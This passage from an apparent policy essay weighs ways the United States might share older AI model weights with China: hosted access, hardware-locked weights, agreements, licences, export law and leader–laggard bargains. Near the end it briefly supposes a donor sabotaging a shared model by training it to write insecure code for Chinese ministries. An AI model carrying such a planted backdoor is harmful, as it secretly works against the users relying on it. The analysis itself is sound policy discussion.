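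Rival suppliers quickly used the order in their marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model any business could run on its own hardware. The Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order. The slogans may have been, but GLM-5.2 itself was not, because a model like that takes longer than a day to train. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the order, so price and quality probably explain more of it than fear of being cut off.

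The share price of a Chinese laboratory, apparently Z.ai, roughly doubled after the suspension, according to a letter from five US senators that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published in August. The senators worried that customers and allies would turn to Chinese models if they could not predict when Washington might cut off their access to US models.

Relying on a hosted model makes sense for a recipient if *a* is greater than *h* × *K*, where *a* is what the model is worth to it each month beyond the best free alternative, *h* is the chance each month that the donor cuts off access, and *K* is the loss from the disruption that follows. If that loss equals two years of the model's advantage, the recipient should rely on the model only if the monthly risk is below 1 in 24, or about 4%. For an older model *a* is small, and it falls to zero once free models catch up. Even a slight risk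 of losing access then makes the free model the better choice.

A rival would be warier of relying on the model than Britain or Japan would, because the donor is most likely to cut it off during a crisis, when *K* is highest. China could still use an American model for work that can be interrupted without much harm, such as translating technical papers. But limiting its use to such work would weaken any American threat to withdraw access, because China would depend less on the model.

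A company also can't guarantee a rival government continued access. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but carried it out the same evening. The Chinese government would have to trust both the provider and whoever was US president.

### Weights locked to hardware

A hardware lock is meant to let the donor cut off access even after the weights have left its country. It relies on remote attestation, in which a distant machine proves what software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and keeps a list of the matching public keys. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of every program the machine loads. The donor's server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints. The random number stops the recipient from replaying an old answer.

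If the signature is genuine and the fingerprints match approved software, the server sends the decryption key for the weights in a form only that chip can read. For a permit to expire after thirty days, the chip also needs a clock that the recipient can't turn back. A recipient that wanted to keep its machines off the internet could carry permits to them on a drive.

The approved software could include a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, or a daily limit on how much text the model writes. These would let the donor enforce some conditions without reading the recipient's questions. A recipient with secrets would prefer this, but the donor would lose most of its ability to notice new kinds of misuse. It might never learn that someone had found a way past the filter, though it could demand a better one before issuing the next permit.

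Engineers have already built most of the parts for such a lock. Cloud companies use similar locks to let customers process private data on rented machines without the cloud company being able to read it, and Nvidia has offered a version on its AI chips since the H100 generation. These products have to withstand intruders and dishonest employees, but a donor's lock would have to withstand the recipient, who owns the building where the machines are kept.

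Commercial locks have done badly against people with physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For under $1,000, they built a device that records the encrypted traffic between a server's main processor and its memory. They used the recordings to recover the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign reports on the software they are running. With those keys they could forge proof that a machine was running protected software when it was not, and they showed that this could also defeat the checks on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against this kind of physical attack. A chip designed to resist it could do better, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens it, but there is little public evidence of how such a chip would fare against a state laboratory.

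The recipient also needs to succeed only once, because after extracting the weights from one machine, it can run the model on any suitable chips it owns. Suppose each attempt to open a chip has a 1% chance of success and destroys the chip when it fails. A state willing to lose 300 chips would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting the weights. The donor could make this harder by supplying few chips and asking to inspect them, since the recipient would have difficulty explaining 300 missing chips.

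A lock on an older model doesn't have to last as long. In the earlier example, a shared model stays ahead of free ones for only about four months, so a lock that takes a government laboratory a year to break would be enough. The same lock would be a poor choice for a model that had to stay secret for a decade. An older model would also need a longer-lasting lock if it had a dangerous skill that free models were slow to acquire.

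China might refuse the arrangement anyway. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether H20 chips contained hidden ways for outsiders to track them or shut them down, which Nvidia denied. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that when Washington later approved limited sales of the stronger H200, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it, even though it outperformed the Chinese chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as an effort to build demand for Chinese chips. If Beijing discourages purchases of ordinary American chips for that reason, it is unlikely to welcome chips with an acknowledged off switch.

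### What nuclear weapon locks suggest

In the 1960s the United States fitted permissive action links to its nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies. These devices prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, so neither a host country nor a rogue officer could use one alone. Locked weights are a similar idea, but in the NATO case the hosts were allies and American soldiers guarded the weapons.

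The United States also shared the technology of these locks with the Soviet Union, its main rival, to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, says this worked partly because American and Soviet experts had a history of contact. Similar efforts with China and Pakistan failed for lack of such contact, although circumstances tended to favour sharing. American officials also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could make war more likely overall.

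RAND sees the same danger in sharing AI safety technology. Training a model on human ratings can teach it to respect freedom or to repeat Communist Party ideology, and a test of hacking skill can also be used to train hackers. RAND therefore thinks it is safer to begin with subjects such as AI accident reporting, which China's rules already require and which American officials might learn from. It accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most technical secrets themselves, but argues that a delay of a few months could still matter.

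The Soviet case supports giving a rival a locked model less than it first appears to. Washington shared the technology for locking weapons, but not the weapons themselves. The Soviet Union used that technology on its own arsenal and held its own codes, so it gave up no control by accepting American help. If a rival accepted locked model weights, the donor would hold the key. RAND's advice about early contact applies best to AI models. Chinese engineers would want to examine a lock in detail before trusting it with ministry secrets, and that would be easier if they already knew the people who designed it.

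### Bare weights under an agreement

Once a recipient has an unlocked copy of the weights, the provider has to trust it to keep any conditions. An agreement could forbid the recipient to publish the weights, train the model further, use it for hacking or keep it at more than one site. It could also allow inspections. Inspectors can count the machines in a data centre and read its logs, but they have little chance of finding another copy in a different building, because a drive holding a model the size of Kimi K3 would fit in a coat pocket. Inspection is easier in arms control, where inspectors usually look for missiles, reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and hard to move.

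A ban on using the model for cyberattacks may be the condition a donor cares about most, and it could be the hardest to enforce. If someone later broke into an American bank, the donor might suspect a breach but be unable to prove it. The attack code would not show which model wrote it, and a Chinese open-weight model might have written it just as well.

A ban on publishing the model is easier to police because a breach is visible, and a different watermark in each recipient's copy could help the donor tell whose copy had leaked. A recipient could still get around the ban through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's outputs, and then publishing the new model.

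If the donor did prove a breach, it could impose sanctions or refuse to share later models, but the recipient would still have the model it had already received. Such an agreement is therefore most believable when it requires things the recipient would do anyway, such as keeping the weights away from criminals in its own country.

### A public licence

A developer that publishes weights can still set terms for everyone who downloads them. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Other licences forbid certain uses, such as military work, but they can be enforced only against users whom a court can reach.

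Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised and described the model as outdated, but it had no way to stop the researchers. The episode shows that a rival's military researchers will use an older American model if it is free, though it is unclear how much ChatBIT helped them.

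### What American export law can reach

An American company would face stricter rules if it gave an older model to China privately than if it published the model. The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces. They cover physical goods and "technology", meaning information needed to develop or use controlled items. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

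A transfer of weights to one government is the easiest case for regulators. Rozenshtein says weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. The Commerce Department could demand a licence by sending the company a letter, as it did in June, and attach conditions on who else might receive the file. It could do this for both locked and bare weights, since both leave the country.

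It is much more doubtful that export controls cover hosted access, despite the June order, because the customer never holds the weights. The controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to such use. The June letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality.

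The rules require a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review doubts that letting a foreigner inside the United States query a model counts as one. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to technology is not a release. The department could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But its rules already exempt a program's machine-readable code from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can use it to reconstruct something like the original code. One customer sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted it a week later, leaving the legal question unresolved.

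Published weights fall largely outside the rules, which exclude widely disseminated software. The Biden administration kept to this principle even when it tried to control weights directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export a closed model's weights to any country if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. King & Spalding, another law firm, notes in *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* that the rule left out open-weight models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Reddie describes the licence requirement as still in place but unenforced, though the distinction makes little practical difference.

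As a result, a company might need a licence to send an old model to one ministry in Beijing, yet could put the same file on Hugging Face and let the ministry download it. The law is therefore stricter about the transfer that reaches fewer people, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a similar complaint about the 2025 rule. There are reasons for the exemption, however. Reddie points out that nobody can contain weights after publication, and Harvard Law Review traces the exemption to the constitutional protection of free access to information. That protection would also make it legally risky for the government to block a release in advance, which is the only time a block could work.

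The newer American safety review lets companies voluntarily submit models to the government before release, but it apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after a model is published if governments apply them at the right points. Advanced chips are an obvious target for these controls, because the largest models are of little use without them. Controls on physical goods have also worked better than controls on software and data, according to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026).

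If the US government decided to share a model with China, it could grant the export licence, so the main obstacles would be political. Export law would matter more for stopping an American company from sending a model on its own. But after a company sends the file, a court can fine the company and still has no way to make Beijing delete its copy.

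## Whether a rival can be asked for restraint in return

A donor that can't take a model back can still decide whether to send the next one. It could promise a steady supply of older models on condition that the rival stays out of the most dangerous research, and end the supply if the rival breaks its word.

### A bargain between a leader and a laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses such a bargain as a game between two states. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs. GovAI's public abstract gives the main results. The full paper is a preliminary draft and no journal version seems to have appeared, so its numbers are provisional.

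Both states start with some knowledge about AI, and the leader has more. In each round, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research brings a discovery with a fixed probability, and may separately cause an accident that hurts both states. The state with more knowledge then decides how much of its extra knowledge to share. The rounds continue until one state makes a breakthrough, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries that will take, and the laggard can overtake the leader by luck.

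Each piece of knowledge produces a benefit in every later round. If both states have it, each gets half the benefit, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets all of it. The leader therefore gives up half the benefit of any discovery it shares. The first state to reach the breakthrough gains a further sum in every round afterwards, and the other state loses a sum in each of those rounds.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If the gap is one discovery, the leader always shares the previous generation. If the leader skips a handover or the laggard does any research, the agreement ends for good. While it lasts, the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one state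 is trying out new technology.

### Neither too close nor too far behind

In Stafford and Trager's example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery each round, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Winning the race is worth 1 a round and losing it is worth −4. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it refuses the bargain because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses. Both accept only when the gap is two, a pattern they call the Goldilocks effect.

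The leader refuses because, in the paper's model, withholding a discovery is worth more to it than avoiding the laggard's accidents. A discovery earns 0.9 a round, so keeping one back brings the leader an extra 0.45 in every later round. With the future discounted by 5% a round, that is worth about 8.6 today. If the laggard did research, its accidents would reduce the leader's payoff by an average of 0.25 a round until the breakthrough, or about 2.7 in all. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if the leader is also afraid enough of losing, and it isn't once the laggard is three discoveries behind.

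Higher stakes can make a bargain easier to reach. If the loser's penalty is 1 a round instead of 4, the laggard accepts the bargain but the leader refuses it, whatever the gap between them.

A bargain requires a middling gap only when ordinary discoveries are valuable. By the same calculation, with the other numbers unchanged, a laggard far behind would give up without being asked if a discovery was worth less than about 0.33 a round, because research would not be worthwhile. Between about 0.33 and 0.5, the laggard would continue, but the leader would find it worthwhile to share to prevent accidents, however wide the gap. Above 0.5, a bargain is possible only with a middling gap, and if discoveries are valuable enough, no bargain is possible at any gap.

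It is hard to convert China's lag of six to eight months into a number of discoveries, and China's view of its position matters as much as its actual position. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a proposed US-Chinese agreement called AI 2040: Plan A, argues that an American lead of perhaps eight months probably wouldn't persuade China to accept an invasive deal. China leads in batteries, robots and electricity generation, and may not believe that a few months in AI could decide its future. One of the plan's writers conceded that this would weaken China's reasons to agree, but added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind usually does.

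The restraint in the game is also extreme. For China, giving up research would mean stopping work at the labs that publish the world's best open-weight models. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement could allow related research, as long as it stayed well short of the breakthrough.

### Why sharing can work where payments fail

The leader could instead pay the laggard to do no research. But the leader's own research would continue, so the gap would widen, and the leader would have less and less reason to pay. Suppose it would stop paying once the gap reached ten discoveries. The laggard would expect this and start racing at nine. The leader would expect that and stop paying at nine, so the laggard would start racing at eight. The same reasoning applies to each smaller gap, back to the first day, so neither side would sign the deal. If the leader instead made a single large payment,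 the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

Sharing older knowledge keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard the same. The laggard is as able to resume racing in the fifth year as in the first, so the leader has the same reason to keep its promise. Payments can still work when discoveries are rare, because the leader would then keep paying for a long time. In some versions of the game, only payments work.

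This advantage depends on what the leader shares. Stafford and Trager distinguish hosted access from sharing knowledge as a way to compensate the laggard, because the laggard uses the technology without learning how it works. Hosted access to an old American model could therefore leave Chinese laboratories further behind each year, as payments would. Sharing only the weights falls between hosted access and sharing knowledge, because Chinese engineers could build on them but would not get the training recipe.

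Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. If the leader always shared everything more than a year old, the laggard would get training methods and failed experiments as well as finished models. This would help the laggard stay in the race much more than old weights would, but the leader would also be giving away much more. And if progress sped up, a fixed lag in months would leave the laggard further behind in knowledge.

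### Cheating by either side

The bargain can hold even when the laggard could secretly break it. In one version of the game, the laggard can do research in secret while receiving the leader's older discoveries. It can't openly use anything the leader hasn't shared, and an accident would reveal that research. Stafford and Trager find cases where the laggard would still gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. In other cases the laggard stays honest without any monitoring, for instance because the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very harmful.

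In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises one piece of knowledge every few rounds. This can work too, but an unlucky leader may run out of things to share, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader has run out or is cheating.

A follower that is better able to race is also more dangerous if it cheats on an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that began cheating after two years would catch up in under six months. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it needs. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth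 the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

These figures describe an invented scenario, and Gan does not model gifts of older AI models. Gan finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An old model that wrote good research code would probably have a similar but smaller effect. Keeping the follower able to race makes the leader's promise more believable, but it gives the leader less time to react if the follower cheats.

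### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else. American intelligence had judged several of the objectors capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the version the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 promises members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

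Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. Some states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough away that help with reactors seemed a good trade for not building one.

Scholars disagree about how much the trade achieved. Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping members, and notes that it also helped some countries outside the treaty. Several studies have found that countries given civilian assistance were more likely to seek weapons. But Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of assistance persuaded some countries to join, especially once most suppliers began requiring such commitments after India's nuclear explosion in 1974.

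The NPT is weak evidence for a bargain between superpowers. It required restraint from countries without the bomb and let the United States, the Soviet Union and China keep theirs. Enforcement would also be harder against China. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the IAEA can inspect sites and refer violations to the UN Security Council, but can't punish anyone itself. If an AI agency worked the same way, China could veto any punishment of its own violations.

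Nuclear suppliers also keep some leverage after they build a reactor, because it needs fuel and spare parts for decades, whereas an AI model's weights keep working without the donor. Civilian nuclear technology can help a weapons programme, but it is easier to separate from weapons than an AI model's programming skill is from its ability to hack.

### What public release does to the bargain

Trading older models for restraint works only if the rival loses something by racing. Suppose racing is worth 3 to the rival and the donor's older models are worth 4. If the donor stops sharing when the rival races, the rival has to choose between 3 and 4, so it holds back. If the models are public, the rival gets 4 by holding back and 3 + 4 = 7 by racing, so it races.

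This assumes that the two values simply add up. In practice, the older models could make racing either less useful or more so.

| Effect of the older models | Race without them | Hold back with them | Race with them | Choice if racing ends the supply | Choice if they are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The values add up | 3 | 4 | 7 | Hold back | Race |
| They provide much of what racing would bring | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | Hold back | Hold back |
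| They speed up the rival's research | 3 | 4 | 9 | Hold back | Race |
| They make a hopeless race worth running | −1 | 4 | 5 | Hold back | Race |

In the second row, public release leads the rival to hold back without any bargain. Suppose racing would bring benefits of 10 at a cost of 7, which gives the original net benefit of 3. If the older models already provide 3.5 of those benefits, racing adds only 6.5, still at a cost of 7, so the rival is better off holding back. In general, the rival holds back even when the models are public if this overlap in benefits is larger than the net benefit of racing without the models.

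Restraint in return is most likely if the rival mainly wants useful AI for its hospitals and factories. It is less likely if the rival wants to reach a decisive breakthrough first, because an older model can't give it that. Older models might still reduce the rival's fear of coming second, which would make racing less valuable to it and move it closer to the second row. The last row shows the opposite danger, that publishing a model starts a race the rival would not otherwise have entered.

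The value of 4 includes only what the rival can't get elsewhere. A model shared a year after launch currently adds nothing to what anyone can download, so it would be worth 0 and the rival would race. But the best free models are Chinese. If Chinese laboratories stopped work under the agreement, free models would fall further behind the frontier, and older American models would become more valuable to China. So the bargain could be worth more to China a year after signing than at the start.

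Another developer could also ruin the bargain by publishing an equally good model. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from publishing models it wanted to trade, which would be legally risky.

### The leverage is in models not yet shared

Even in a targeted transfer, the donor loses some leverage each time it hands over weights. Suppose the rival already has half of the older models, worth 2, and will get the other half, also worth 2, only if it holds back. If racing is worth 3, the rival gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. It races because racing is worth more than the models it has yet to receive.

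Many small deliveries are therefore better than a few large ones, provided nobody knows which will be the last. If each delivery is worth 1 and the rival knows that only two remain, it will race if racing would gain it 3. A donor that foresaw this would stop sooner, the rival would foresee that too, and the agreement could collapse in the same way as a promise of payments. Suppose instead that the next delivery is certain and each later one has an 80% chance of following the one before. The future deliveries are then worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which adds up to 5. This total is the same each time the rival decides whether to race. Stafford and Trager's game has no fixed end either, because nobody knows when the breakthrough will come.

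Hosted access gives the donor more leverage, because the donor can withdraw models it has already shared as well as withhold new ones. But hosted access also leaves the rival less able to race, so the rival has less reason to trust that the supply will continue.

A donor that releases models publicly could try the same approach by announcing that it will stop publishing if the rival races. The rival would then stand to lose future models, as it would under a private agreement. The threat is less believable, though, because stopping would also hurt users at home and abroad, and other developers might publish similar models anyway.

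### The possibility of a hidden better model

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that if two countries promised to share their best models, either could develop a better one in secret and give its rival an inferior version. If a donor openly offers older models, both sides already know that something better exists, but the rival still needs to know how much better, because it might accept being two discoveries behind but not five.

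Outsiders find it hard to judge whether a developer is holding back. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two competing companies that can each slow down to reduce the risk of a disaster, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. When each company can see what the other has developed, both may slow down because each expects that if it races, the other will too. Restraint is harder to maintain if new abilities stay hidden until deployment, especially if the delay is long, because a company can build a bigger lead before its competitor responds.

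More information doesn't always reduce the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close presumably compete harder.

As a remedy, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory, which might combine the top researchers from a leading American company and a leading Chinese one. Both governments would put their AI investment into it so that it had the most computing power in the world. Each country would receive its own version of the same underlying model, and the two would split the computing power for running AI roughly equally. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else, each country would know it had access to the best AI available.

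The plan depends heavily on that condition, since either government could secretly improve on the laboratory's ideas at home. But a secret laboratory is probably easier to detect than a secret model, because it needs a very large number of chips, while a model is only a file. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes an inspection scheme that would let the United States confirm that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in places it could audit, and would give China similar access. A joint laboratory would also require the leader to give up its whole lead, a much bigger concession than sharing last year's model.

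Publishing a model's weights does little to show that the donor has no better model. Testing one model can't rule out another, and a government that received the weights privately could run the same tests as the public. Publishing does help with the smaller worry that the donor has sabotaged the rival's copy, for example by training it to write insecure code for Chinese ministries. If everyone receives the same file, outside researchers might find the sabotage, and the donor risks harming its own companies too.

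### Why some people want the research itself to be open

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published AI 2040: Plan A in July 2026. The plan recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. A central part of it is "total research transparency", under which everyone can see almost anything an AI researcher can see.

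A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by a staff member of the evaluation group METR, explains how open research would help outsiders scrutinize AI companies. METR currently has to work out in advance what to ask the companies and justify each detail it wants to publish. If all research were open, outsiders could notice problems they had not thought to ask about, and competing companies could point out violations immediately. The post acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

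In the online discussion of the plan, one commenter instead wanted to give only vetted researchers access to advanced AI research and make leaking a serious crime. Chinese officials would be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. The commenter feared that someone would otherwise publish a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware.

A commenter, apparently Lukas Finnveden, replied that both governments would learn of such a method under this arrangement. Each would probably have more computing power and knowledge than any outsider, so either could break the agreement and run superhuman AI without the other knowing. The commenter still preferred secrecy, because any delay would leave more time to find a solution.

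Finnveden's point is a strong objection to relying on secrecy, because the two governments that would still be informed are the ones best able to cheat. Openness might not stop them, since each could secretly use published findings. But it gives more people the knowledge to recognise signs of cheating, and it reduces the reward for discovering dangerous methods, because companies can't keep the methods to themselves. Plan A also aims to slow the discovery of new methods and to get most of its progress from additional computing power, which is harder to hide.

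This debate is about research findings, and neither side's argument supports publishing older weights. Plan A would keep weights secure even from the researchers working on the models. It would also ban further advanced open-weight models, though one of its authors said the plan would still work without the ban. To detect cheating, a rival needs to know what a donor is training now, and an old model's weights reveal little about that.

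Total transparency would also leave the leader with no older discoveries to trade for restraint, since the laggard would already have them. Plan A relies on inspection and retaliation instead. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, each country could destroy the other's AI computing power but would lose its own as a result.

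## Who gains on whom

Sharing an older model changes each side's lead over the others, even if the rival offers no restraint in return. Suppose that, on an invented scale, the donor's best model scores 100, the rival's best scores 80, and the best model available to everyone else scores 75. The donor then shares an older model that scores 90.

| | Donor | Rival | Everyone else | Donor's lead over rival | Rival's lead over everyone else |
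|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 100 | 80 | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| Targeted transfer | 100 | 90 | 75 | 10 | 15 |
| Public release | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Both routes leave the rival 10 points behind the donor, so a donor that cared only about its lead would have no reason to prefer one over the other. But third parties, such as the Indian government, a German software company and a criminal gang, end up 15 points behind the rival after a targeted transfer and level with it after a public release.

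Public release also cuts the donor's lead over everyone else from 25 points to 10, which could reduce its sales. Anthropic still charges for its older Mythos models, and a customer satisfied with a model that scores 90 would have no reason to keep paying. A transfer to Beijing would cost Anthropic few sales, because it already prohibits use of its products from within China.

Each side uses the best model it has, so the effect of sharing a model depends on its score. A model that scored 78 would not help the rival, which already has one at 80, but it would lift everyone else from 75 to 78. Publishing it would therefore narrow the rival's lead over third parties, while giving it to the rival alone would change nothing. Publishing has this effect only if the rival keeps its best models private. As far as outsiders can tell, China publishes models about as good as any it has, so at present the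 rival and everyone else should probably both be scored at 80.

### Skill, outside help and leaks

In the table, every country gets the full benefit of a model it can download, but a country with few engineers might not. Suppose the rival gains the full 10 points, but a less prepared country gains only half of its possible 15 and reaches 82.5. The rival's lead over that country then grows from 5 points to 7.5. Public release narrows the rival's lead only over countries that get more than two-thirds of the possible benefit. It widens the lead over countries that get less than that. A targeted transfer would widen the lead even more, except over countries that would get nothing from a public release.

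Outside help could raise the rival above 90 with either a targeted transfer or a public release. With a targeted transfer, the donor might send engineers and manuals to get the model working in the rival's ministries. If that help were worth 3 points, the donor's lead would shrink to 7. With a public release, strangers would adapt the model and post their versions online, where the rival could download them. The donor could use the same improvements, but a technique that fixes a weakness in an old model may do little for a newer one that no longer has it.

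A leak turns the targeted transfer into something close to a public release. At the 10% yearly risk used earlier, a single recipient has a 19% chance of leaking the weights within two years, which lowers the rival's expected lead over everyone else from 15 points to about 12. That average is useful for comparing the routes, but the actual lead would stay at 15 points until a leak and then disappear over anyone willing to use a stolen model.

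### National computing capacity

A model's score measures what one copy can do. A country's power also depends on how many copies it can run, which depends on how many chips it has. If two governments have the same weights but one has nine times the computing capacity, that government can run roughly nine times as many copies.

In November 2026 Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units on Horinger's buildings in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the site uses. They estimated that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that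 analysts use as a unit of computing power, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

A single site is only a rough guide to a country's computing power. The gap between the leading chipmakers is wider, with Nvidia set to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one. The gap between the countries is presumably narrower than the gap between the companies because China also has American chips and other domestic suppliers, while Nvidia sells to the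 whole world.

Parrack's essay is about whether the United States could safely slow its AI research, but its argument also applies to sharing models. Parrack thinks the real American advantage is computing capacity rather than a few months' lead in models. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China and do research faster. Parrack guesses that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing capacity of a Chinese one might progress 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. If that is right, giving China an older model would harm the United States less than the fall from 20 points to 10 suggests.

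A free model could still help China by saving it research, a benefit the scores don't measure. Parrack imagines China using half its capacity for research and half for running models. If China's total is 1 and the American total is 9, and the United States matches China's 0.5 on research, it has 8.5 left for running models, or 17 times China's 0.5. If the donor's older models were good enough that China stopped its own research and used all its capacity to run them, the American advantage in running models would fall from 17 times to 8.5. This is an upper limit on the effect, because China would be very unlikely to stop research entirely, but a shared model could increase the number of copies China runs as well as improve each one.

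An old model can also be expensive to run. Anthropic sold Mythos 5, which was at least as good as Mythos Preview, for less than half the price. If the prices reflect how much computing each model needs, a country short of chips could run fewer than half as many copies of Mythos Preview as of Mythos 5. China might therefore prefer a smaller model of its own for everyday work and keep the American one for difficult problems.

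Unequal computing capacity weakens the case for the table's "0" between the rival and third parties. If each copy of a large model needs the equivalent of 16 H100s, China's Horinger site could run about 5,000 copies at once, and a small country with 160 such chips could run ten. These figures are approximate because memory also limits the number of copies. Public release would give both countries equally good copies, but China would have 500 times as many at that one site. For work that needs huge numbers of copies, such as monitoring a country's phone calls, releasing the models to everyone instead of giving them only to China would change the small country's position much less than the table suggests. It would make more difference for tasks that need only a few good copies, such as finding a flaw in one piece of software or planning a biological attack.

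### The sale of older chips to China

The United States has already tried selling its rival an older technology. Washington began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip from the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell, if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications individually the next month, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

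Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. Nvidia did not explain why. The US government had issued new export rules the day before Nvidia announced the halt, but the Chinese government was also holding back imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval to enter the mainland in bulk, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

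An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had roughly seven times the computing power of Horinger and half that of Colossus 2. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued against a larger sale, estimating that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029, and would help its laboratories close the gap with American models.

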